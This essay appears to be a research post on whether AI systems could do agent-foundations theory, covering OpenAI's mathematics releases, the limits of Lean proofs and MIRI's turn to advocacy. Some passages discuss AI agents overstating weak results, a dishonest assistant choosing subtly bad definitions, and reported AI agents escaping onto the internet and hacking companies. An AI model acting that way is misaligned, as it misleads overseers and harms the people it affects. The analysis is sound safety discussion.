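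On this view, people mostly contribute direction and save the AI systems very little work. Soares's toy model includes pieces of serial research that would each take people 25 years. If AI works 25 times as fast, each piece takes a year, and an extra year of human work beforehand saves about two weeks. A theorist who expects to hand the research over to AI should therefore spend less time on proofs and more on writing down what the problem is, what a solution would have to do, and why earlier attempts failed.

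Nobody knows whether AI would speed up serial work like this. Mis-Understandings, a commenter on Nesov's post, suggested that AI might add parallel researchers faster than it speeds up any single line of thought. In Soares's model, adding researchers beyond the fortieth doesn't help. AI systems might replace slightly wrong concepts faster than the new generations of researchers that Soares thought necessary would, because a new copy of an AI has no career invested in the old framework. But every copy has learned from the same human literature and could share its mistakes.

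### Who would put AI systems to work on it?

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the handover will happen only if someone chooses to make it. The leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI workforce studies, or will leave the decision to AI agents. If whoever decides doesn't respect an agenda, it will probably get none of that workforce, and the human work on it will be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should put much of their effort into gaining credibility and convincing other people of how their work helps. He also expected a period when AI agents can carry out research but not manage it, and companies want human experts to supervise them. Theorists without credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. Dewey found few AI researchers enthusiastic about agent foundations, which puts the field in a weak position on both counts.

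John Wentworth thought that company leaders would hardly matter. He argued that rivals could close any company's lead, and that models close to the best were on sale to the public, so anyone could use them on any agenda. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade executives. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and will use more of it themselves than they sell if AI starts to speed up AI research. Even if outsiders work faster than before, he argued, they lose if the arrival of dangerous AI speeds up more. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would run short of computing power, and pointed out that outsiders need only one company to keep selling access. Thane Ruthenis then suggested that companies might all stop selling their best models once those became very useful for cyberattacks.

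OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 gives each side some support. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI tried about eleven problems for every one it published on, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the real price per published result is about eleven times higher, which a small nonprofit could still pay.

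It couldn't buy the model, though. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described it as not public at the end of November. So Wentworth looks right about the cost of routine theoretical work, and Ruthenis had reason to worry about access. Teixeira's point about computing power applies better to the hardest problems. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its model had solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives the working time as about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and verify the proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem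 claimed OpenAI had used their data and ideas and spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the central problems of agent foundations are nearly as hard, theorists would need a company's support after all.

### Hundreds of proofs and one sign error

The October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, in fields from number theory and geometry to logic and theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. By Leech and colleagues' account, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. (The true success rate could be higher,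 if OpenAI held back correct but minor results.)

One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and nobody had previously excluded any strip of fixed width. OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard public library. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore be confident of the result after reading those nine lines, without first reading the paper.

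Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and just one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but is concerned about those that have no Lean proof yet and expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

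An error rate that is tolerable in separate results can make a theory built from them unreliable. The model also produced a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a decades-old question in logic. That proof rests on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the conclusion would have an 86% chance of being right, and a theory that needed ten such results in a row would have a 60% chance. Soares expects alignment theory to need long chains like this. AI systems that worked through them quickly would have to formalise each step as they went, or people would soon be unable to tell how much of the theory was sound.

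### What a proof checker can't check

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, but not that those definitions are the right ones. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. For a famous problem in number theory, experts can do this by comparing the two versions. In agent foundations, there is often no original statement to compare with, because researchers are still looking for a good one.

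This could go wrong if, for example, an AI system defined a "safe agent" by a list of conditions and proved in Lean that every safe agent lets people switch it off. If the conditions contradicted each other, no agent could meet them, and the theorem would be true only because there are no safe agents. Lean would still accept the proof. The agent choosing between five and ten dollars fooled itself with the same kind of empty conditional. Somebody would probably catch the contradiction by asking for one example of a safe agent. It would be much harder to catch a definition that a few harmless programs meet but no capable AI ever could.

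"Logical Induction" proposes a criterion for a good reasoner and proves that a program can meet it. Given the criterion, an AI system like OpenAI's might now find the proof, and Lean could check it. But somebody first had to think of judging a reasoner by whether traders could exploit it, and no program could have certified that this was the right standard.

The division is imperfect because mathematics also provided much of the evidence for the standard. The algorithm turned out to have many desirable properties that its designers hadn't aimed for, which is a good sign that they had found a natural definition. AI systems could use this by proposing thousands of definitions and counting how many desired properties they can prove from each. Part of the search for concepts would then be machine-checkable. People would still have to write the list of properties, and a system that searches hard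 enough may find a definition that satisfies the list in a way nobody intended.

There seems to be no public AI-produced result in agent foundations that compares with those in mathematics. This may be because the field has too few precisely stated problems to give a theorem-prover. AI may be able to supply some of the questions as well. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the very specific questions its model answered, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, it's easier to think of a new question in a mature field, where the definitions are settled, than to find the first good definition in a young one.

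### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the judgement that open-ended research takes. They obtained two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for experiments and full web access. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's version of their own paper as they would a conference submission.

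The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

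Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models were already available, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them. Even so, the result is some evidence against Nesov's view. He wants theorists to prepare good questions, and these agents received a good question chosen by experts but got little further than the experts' first ideas.

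Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, asked how sure anyone is that agent foundations is heading in the right direction. He warned that a flawed agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. Their failure to abandon dead ends makes this more likely. Theorists can reduce the risk by handing over the problems and failed solutions separately from their preferred approach. For example, the puzzle about a distant digit of pi would remain even if the market were the wrong way to solve it.

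AI agents have done much better at alignment work with a measurable target, which agent foundations lacks. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' automated researchers (August 2026), which retrained language models to remove known faults, could use a score to check whether a change had helped.

### Plausible, wrong and possibly hostile

Early in 2025 Wentworth argued that disaster is more likely to come through "slop", meaning research that looks right but isn't, than through AI that schemes against its developers. In his scenario, an early AI system offers a plausible but flawed solution to alignment, neither the system nor the developers notice the flaw, and they build something far more capable on top of it. Abram Demski found this plausible in "Anti-Slop Interventions?" (2025) and concluded that people who care about safety should want AI that makes fewer such errors, even though the same improvement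 makes it more useful for capabilities research.

The mathematics manuscripts show how hard slop can be to spot, even for experts. Information Age reports that a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems found it unintelligible and said he would have rejected it as a journal editor. When the magazine's writer asked ChatGPT about the release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. Without a formal proof, a reader has no quick way to tell which of the two AI systems is wrong.

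A formal proof doesn't remove all of this confusion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, so people studying the paper weren't studying the proof that the computer had checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

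Correct mathematics that nobody can follow is mostly a nuisance for a number theorist, but it could defeat the purpose of agent foundations. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians reward solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI had collected the rewards without supplying the understanding. If the theory is meant to clear up people's confusion about agency, a theory they can't follow would fail. Engineers might still build an agent from it if they understood the definitions and could rely on Lean to check the proofs.

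An AI assistant that tries to mislead people is a worse problem than one that makes mistakes. Replying to Nesov, a commenter named Haiku objected that the AI that would be asked to help is itself misaligned, and that AI is getting harder to correct as it becomes more powerful. Kabir Kumar added that systems able to do a large share of long-term alignment research are unlikely to be passive tools. Nesov's plan is circular if AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment.

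Using AI systems to do the theory is less circular than it looks, because a model that people can keep honest with present methods might do the theory for a more capable successor that they can't. People also don't have to trust the author of a Lean proof, as long as they trust Lean and have read the definitions. But a dishonest assistant could still choose bad definitions, and this is where it could do the most damage with the least risk of discovery. The best protection would be people who have worked on the problem long enough to notice one. This seems a better reason for human theorists to continue than saving AI systems some labour, but it only holds if those theorists are still around when the AI output arrives.

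### What would justify raising the chance to 10%?

If AI help raised the theory's chance of being ready by the end of 2027 from 1% to 10%, the early forecaster's overall chance of readiness would rise from 10.1% to 15.5%. The 2027 scenario would then account for 39% of that total, up from about 6%. Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but thought that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. If we roughly translate this into a tenth of the 50% chance for 2045, the chance for 2027 is 5%, half the 10% assumed above.

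The last column of the table shows the results if the forecaster becomes more confident of early automation and changes her probabilities for the three dates from 60/30/10 to 80/15/5.

| Chance the theory is ready by 2027 | Overall chance of readiness | Share from the 2027 scenario | Overall chance with weights 80/15/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | 6% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 24% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 39% | 12.8% |

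If the theory has a 1% chance of being ready by 2027, the shorter timeline reduces its expected payoff by 45%. If the chance is 10%, the reduction is 18%. AI help therefore makes short timelines count against the theory much less, but they would stop counting against it only if the chance of readiness by 2027 reached about 24%, the average for the later dates. The actual threshold is higher, because AI systems would help in the later scenarios too, and theorists would by then have a better agenda to give them.

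A 10% chance requires four things to go right. AI systems that can do the theory have to arrive far enough ahead of the systems that need it. Someone with access has to set them to work on it. The AI systems have to find good definitions as well as proofs. Finally, people have to recognise a good answer. To supply the extra nine points, each of these needs a probability of about 55%, given that the ones before it hold.

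The timing looks better than that, at least for proofs, since OpenAI's model was already solving open problems more than a year before the end of 2027. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, also thought superintelligence could come long after the first rough AGI, which would leave more time for the handover. The odds of access are about even while the best model for mathematics stays inside one company. There is little evidence for the remaining two, and the findings of Kirgis and colleagues are discouraging. A chance of 10% is therefore hard to defend at the end of 2026, though the mathematics alone seems to justify more than 1%.

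A definition from an AI system would do most to change this if agent-foundations researchers adopted it and built on it. Researchers could also test for that ability directly with Kirgis and colleagues' method. Theorists often have an unpublished definition or result, so they could give an AI agent the question that led to it and judge the agent's answer. A few dozen such trials would be better evidence about Nesov's argument than another few hundred theorems.

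Charbel-Raphaël also objected that every hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on testing present models or on policy. Automated researchers slightly weaken the part about testing. If AI can already repair well-measured faults, people have less reason to drop theory to do that work themselves. But they can't yet hand over the search for faults that nobody has thought to measure, and this evidence doesn't make policy work less urgent.

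The gain also shrinks once the theory has to fit the systems people build. With the previous section's 20% chance that the theory applies in 2027, raising readiness from 1% to 10% lifts the overall payoff from 5.4% to 6.5%. AI researchers might also raise that 20% by working out what the theory implies for neural networks. If they doubled it to 40%, the payoff would be 7.7%.

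## Why did MIRI move from research to advocacy?

MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team in June 2024. By then its main aim was to persuade governments to stop the development of AI smarter than people. Its leaders publicly explained most of the steps, so outsiders can check which of the three conditions they had stopped believing in.

MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) describes the years from about 2006 to 2012 as mostly community-building. In 2013 MIRI narrowed its work to research. Singularity University took over its Singularity Summit conference, a separate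 organisation took over its rationality training, and MIRI put less effort into reaching the public. Agent foundations became its main focus.

MIRI's plan in late 2017 was for a careful project with a lead over its rivals to build a limited AI, just capable enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Theory would help earlier, by steering developers towards kinds of AI that people could understand. MIRI now wants a treaty to do what that aligned AI was meant to do.

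### A substitute for gradient descent

In early 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large new idea. In its strategy update that year, MIRI wrote that shorter timelines change which research can produce results before AGI arrives and make it more likely that AGI will resemble present machine learning.

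Despite this belief, MIRI cut back its research on neural networks in 2017. It had started that work in 2016 with an agenda called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". According to its review of the year (MIRI 2018), it had found the problems less obviously tractable than its other research. The people working on them had also moved on to other projects. MIRI put much of its new effort into finding another way to build AI. It later described one aim as "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a substitute for gradient descent in deep learning. This followed the replacement view that if AGI was going to look like deep learning by default, somebody had to offer an alternative before it arrived.

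The new work involved far more programming, and it also suited a shorter timeline because adding people could speed it up. For agent foundations, MIRI had needed recruits whose taste in research was extremely close to its own. MIRI thought the new work would "give out its own guideposts", so good mathematicians and engineers could contribute without such a close match. Under Soares's later model, MIRI was moving from serial work towards work it could divide among more people.

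MIRI also had the money to hire. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, and about 42% of that was in cryptocurrency. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million that year to $7.7 million in 2020.

MIRI kept most of the results to itself. It worried that some of them would help other people build AGI sooner, leaving less time for alignment, and it didn't want its researchers to have to weigh that risk for every result. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the work was.

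### What failed in 2020

By the end of 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress on the new directions but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments. MIRI added that its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals other people were pursuing, so it wasn't conceding the argument to Christiano's side.

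MIRI's 2020 announcement scaled back the research directions begun in 2017, while work on agent foundations and embedded agency was continuing, according to Rob Bensinger, who worked there. He wrote this in an online discussion to correct the reading, which people sometimes give, that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. The person he corrected answered that he had meant any research towards a foundational understanding of agency, which would cover both programmes. That use of the term is defensible, but the difference between the programmes matters here. The 2017 programme was trying to produce a practical rival to deep learning, and its failure is little evidence about whether Garrabrant's kind of mathematics was making progress.

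That mathematics was apparently going reasonably well. The same announcement lists two pieces of agent-foundations research as MIRI's most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose list of possible worlds may leave out the true one. Both address the problem facing Emmy, the agent who is part of the world she is trying to understand.

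Yudkowsky and Soares themselves did stop doing technical research. A colleague later said that in 2020 both would have said they regularly spent working hours on a technical research agenda, but that neither would have said so in 2023. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting research on a smaller scale and writing up its bleak views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no "way out through hard work alone".

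Bensinger gave a more exact account in 2022. As he understood the two men, they thought the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter given how soon they expected AGI. Bensinger himself still considered direct work on alignment the most useful thing the world could be doing, and he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches. At that point MIRI's leaders had given up their own research but had not yet turned to politics.

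### Policy first

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. The communications work was meant to build support for these policies.

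Bourgon gave three main reasons. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible to them that people could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no new algorithms. Second, MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Third, the public had proved willing to listen. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, recounts that Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum that December, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking each of them for their probability of doom.

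"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

He also reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers about when AGI would arrive, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were below ten years, but one was 52, which raised the mean. MIRI doesn't say how many people answered. In 2017, the staff's combined estimate had given a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. Nine years is too short for even one of the 25-year pieces of serial research in Soares's model.

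A senior staff member disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the announcement. The footnote gives only the name Lisa, but this must be Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanks elsewhere in the document and whom MIRI had hired to manage its research. She accepted a short-term push for regulation, but she thought MIRI could do research better than others and should keep a substantial focus on it. She wanted more experimental work, safety standards that regulators could measure, and theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. She also expected more from convincing scientists and the companies' decision makers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

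MIRI partly took Thiergart's advice. In April 2024 it announced a new team for technical research on AI governance, which at first consisted of her and Peter Barnett. But the team would study regulation, and her suggestion about agent foundations had no visible effect.

### The end of the agent-foundations team

The January announcement had mentioned the agent-foundations team only to note that it had stayed the same size, because MIRI hadn't tried to expand it. In its June newsletter, MIRI praised the team's work and reported that Scott Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and "sponsored" it, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or turning it into an independent group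 whose restricted funds MIRI would administer, but decided against both.

Abram Demski's account is blunter. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, from August 2024, he writes that MIRI "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. The decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had been out of work for over a month. (He, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat are now members of the team that Gillen describes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.)

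In December 2024, MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It could have kept paying a handful of theorists, so the move to advocacy partly reflects how much it thought their work was worth.

### Which condition gave way?

The obvious explanation, which MIRI also gave, is that there was too little time. In the same December update, it wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The time condition depends on when AGI arrives and when alignment is solved, and MIRI now expected AGI earlier than before and a solution later. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, which puts a finished theory very far off.

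MIRI still thinks that making AI safe requires understanding it, and if anything thinks so more strongly than in 2013. Nobody at MIRI concludes in these documents that testing and retraining would be enough. In its January 2024 announcement, MIRI complains that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assumes those difficulties away. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding.

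The paradigm condition also became harder to meet, although MIRI says less about it. In 2017, MIRI raised its estimate of the chance that AGI would resemble existing systems. Its attempt to find a substitute for them failed in 2020, and after GPT-4 some staff thought deep learning might reach AGI without a further breakthrough. Each step made it seem less likely that anyone would build AGI on foundations chosen by theorists.

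A sceptic could argue more simply that MIRI's research just went badly, or that advocacy started to look like a better use of its fame. Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in their main project by December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. MIRI then still thought an international halt even less promising than a technical solution, so the prospects for advocacy can't explain their loss of hope. Those prospects do help explain the later turn to advocacy, because Bensinger was still asking for more alignment research in 2022, and by the end of 2023 MIRI was asking for a treaty.

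Poor results are harder to separate from short timelines, since "too slow" is a judgement about both. The public record of agent foundations doesn't look like a collapse. In 2017, for example, progress met or beat Soares's predictions on all three topics that had one. The secret programme has hardly any public record. When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked for a list of what it had produced and what each project had cost, and suggested that it could at least describe the dangerous ones in general terms. MIRI spent at least $34 million from 2019 to 2024, but donors have little information about whether the 2017 idea was wrong or only badly carried out, beyond Soares's statement that he doesn't know.

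Timing doesn't seem to have been the only reason. When MIRI (2024) posted the June newsletter on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor the research that the pause was for. Bensinger replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research and expected to fund more, but that its leadership didn't have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". He personally thought it was good that the field existed. If short timelines had been the only problem, the prospect of a long halt should have restored some of that hope. Most likely, MIRI's leaders thought there was too little time for any theory and had also lost some of their faith in agent foundations.

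### What a halt would be for

Stewart summarizes the new aim as an agreement among governments to stop work on the most advanced AI for as long as it takes to find "some realistic path forward". For theory, this would restore the long timeline by law. In the earlier worked example, the theory has a 1% chance of being ready by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2045, so a halt between those years would help it more than any number of extra theorists.

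A treaty on MIRI's terms could help with the paradigm condition as well. MIRI wants the halt to last until people's understanding of the relevant phenomena has changed drastically. If governments enforced that, developers could resume only with a method that fit the new understanding, whereas after an ordinary delay they could go back to their old methods.

The LessWrong reader's question therefore deserves a fuller answer than it got. Suppose, with MIRI, that disaster is nearly certain without a halt. Let $h$ be the chance of a long halt and $r$ the chance that somebody finds a safe way forward during it. Then

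$$P(\text{success}) \approx h\,r.$$

Suppose the chance of a halt, $h$, is 5%, and the chance that research succeeds given a halt, $r$, is 50%. The chance of success is then 2.5%. Raising $h$ by one percentage point adds half a point, while raising $r$ by one point adds a twentieth of a point. (The inputs are invented, but MIRI has said that a halt is very unlikely.) An organisation that can do either should work on the halt unless raising $r$ by a point costs less than a tenth as much as raising $h$ by a point. Research can also continue during a halt, but it is too late to campaign for one once the dangerous system exists. MIRI can therefore want theory to succeed and still spend its money on politics.

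The same formula shows the weakness of spending nothing on theory. Another reader of the newsletter thought the goal should be to maximise the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights, so a year's delay in which nobody learns anything is worth very little. He thought campaigning alone made sense only if the halt was complete and indefinite, and he saw no clear route to such a halt. A five-year halt helps a field that already has trained researchers and a list of open problems, but does almost nothing for one whose researchers found other jobs in 2024. A few salaries might also be cheap enough to pass the ten-to-one test.

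Someone else in the thread had drafted an open letter against dropping the team. He argued, much as Nesov later did, that its research should be ready for a period when AI could assist with it. The commenter never published the letter. After talking to the researchers, he decided they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agendas without depending on leaders who had no hope in their work. Another reader added that the researchers might now get grants from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

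### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use the halt to make themselves more intelligent, for instance by uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. These enhanced people, rather than present-day theorists, would then work out alignment. Others at MIRI are more hopeful about ordinary researchers.

Part of the reason is that regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume work on AI. Soares thinks human enhancement is far less risky and has much clearer criteria for success. Enhanced people could provide many of the benefits that an aligned AGI was supposed to bring, including protection against other threats to human survival.

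Commenters on the January 2024 announcement raised many of the plan's obvious difficulties. One expected that raising intelligence would require selecting embryos over several generations, which would be far too slow to compete with AI. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points in an embryo, if they could edit that many genes. Even then, the children would need a couple of decades to grow up before they could do research. If a halt began in 2028 and the first enhanced children were born in 2033, they would start work around 2058. If they then did one of Soares's 25-year pieces in half the time, they would finish in about 2070, so the halt would have to last more than 40 years. Uploading might avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody can yet scan a brain in nearly enough detail.

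Another objection to enhancing human intelligence is that existing geniuses have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe, so having more of them might only bring dangerous AI sooner. A halt would answer much of this objection by stopping the dangerous work while allowing safety work to continue, but enhancement without a halt would leave it unanswered. When asked whether MIRI would fund enhancement research, a representative said it would more likely encourage other people to do it.

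### MIRI in 2026

The book became a bestseller, and it now shapes most of what MIRI does. MIRI (2025) reported that its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and that interviews with the two had reached millions of people. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. The Technical Governance Team, which began with Thiergart and Barnett, had moved from asking whether anyone could monitor the world's AI chips to drafting an annotated international agreement. For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help others raise the alarm with their own audiences.

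MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, largely on governance. It mentions its technical alignment research only briefly, as "a small amount" of in-house work.

Nobody knew whether the donors who had funded mathematical research would also fund advocacy. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), returning donors gave 62% of the money that came from individuals. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more. The fundraiser and later gifts brought that to roughly $26 million, enough for a little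 over three years of planned spending from the start of 2026.

MIRI's leaders remain pessimistic about AI. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by reviewing a year in which AI agents at OpenAI had got out onto the internet and hacked other companies. In October, IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement Because AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reported that Soares thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction within the next decade. The hacks support MIRI's claim that developers don't fully control what they train, but they are weaker evidence that a halt is necessary, because the companies involved found out and could still respond.

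### Did MIRI give up too early?

Some critics think that MIRI's despair itself did harm. One commenter on the January 2024 announcement wrote that it had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another answered that an organisation should do what it believes will work, and shouldn't pretend to believe in something else so that others keep trying. That seems right as a point about honesty, but it leaves open whether MIRI's belief was well founded.

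In a longer criticism, one commenter disputes the evidence behind it. By their count, only ten to twenty people had ever tried to find an original line of attack on alignment, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they supposed light travelled, and progress looked impossible until someone dropped the assumption that it existed. If alignment is like that, a long stretch without results is better evidence that the concepts are wrong than that the problem is hard, and a few independent thinkers could make progress quickly. Soares also believes that slightly wrong concepts hold fields back, but he takes this as a reason to expect decades of work. History has examples of both fast progress and decades of work, so the argument widens the range of possible dates more than it shows that the theory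 will come soon.

MIRI has also staked its credibility on a prediction. Another commenter pointed out that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not it really did, the public might stop listening to MIRI about every other danger. Anthropic's low rating of the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5 is the sort of news he meant. Bensinger replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it is wrong about this, people should trust it less on other subjects.

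Wei Dai, who had asked Soares in 2015 what would happen if developers ignored the theory, also replied. He thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident that nobody could. He estimated about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value through misaligned AI and, if alignment succeeded, about a 50% chance of losing it some other way. He considered the combined risk of about 75% more than enough to justify a pause. His argument doesn't require MIRI's certainty, but Bensinger's relies on something close to it. Bensinger wrote that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

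### Was the original bet a bad one?

In December 2025 Dai returned to the 2013 plan in "Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI" ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's early name for aligned AI). He argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, which answers a possible defence of MIRI, that nobody knew then how hard alignment would be and so the plan was worth a try. In his view, a small team working fast and in secret to build a world-changing AI had little chance of finding its own mistakes, and some of the most likely mistakes were philosophical ones that it wouldn't recognise as mistakes. He compares this with cryptography, where experts have published security proofs that the whole field had every reason to attack, and someone has found years later that a proof rested on a false assumption.

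One respondent argued that MIRI's research plan is unlikely to have sped up the race, because DeepMind's founders probably never expected MIRI to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky's talks may have sped it up, since one of them reportedly introduced Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, to the idea of AGI, but they also helped create the field of alignment. Another respondent, who had worked for years on a later version of the plan, didn't think it was reckless to look for a solution as long as the team wouldn't launch anything without one. Dai doubted that such a team would hold back, because people tend to see themselves as careful and their rivals as reckless.

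As early as 2004, Dai suggested that the organisation might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to amplify human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend something close to this today. Dai deserves credit for the idea, although a campaign against AI in 2004 might have achieved very little, because hardly anyone took the technology seriously then.

His argument is aimed at a team that would build the AI, but it also affects how much time a theory needs. If other researchers must spend ten years attacking a theory before anyone can rely on it, the theory has to be finished ten years before the AI arrives. In the worked example, a theory for AI arriving in 2045 would have to be complete by 2035, which has a 15% chance, and one for AI arriving in 2035 would have to exist already. The early forecaster's overall chance of readiness drops from 10.1% to less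 than 2%. For a 50% chance of having a theory that had survived a decade of criticism, she would need a halt until 2055.

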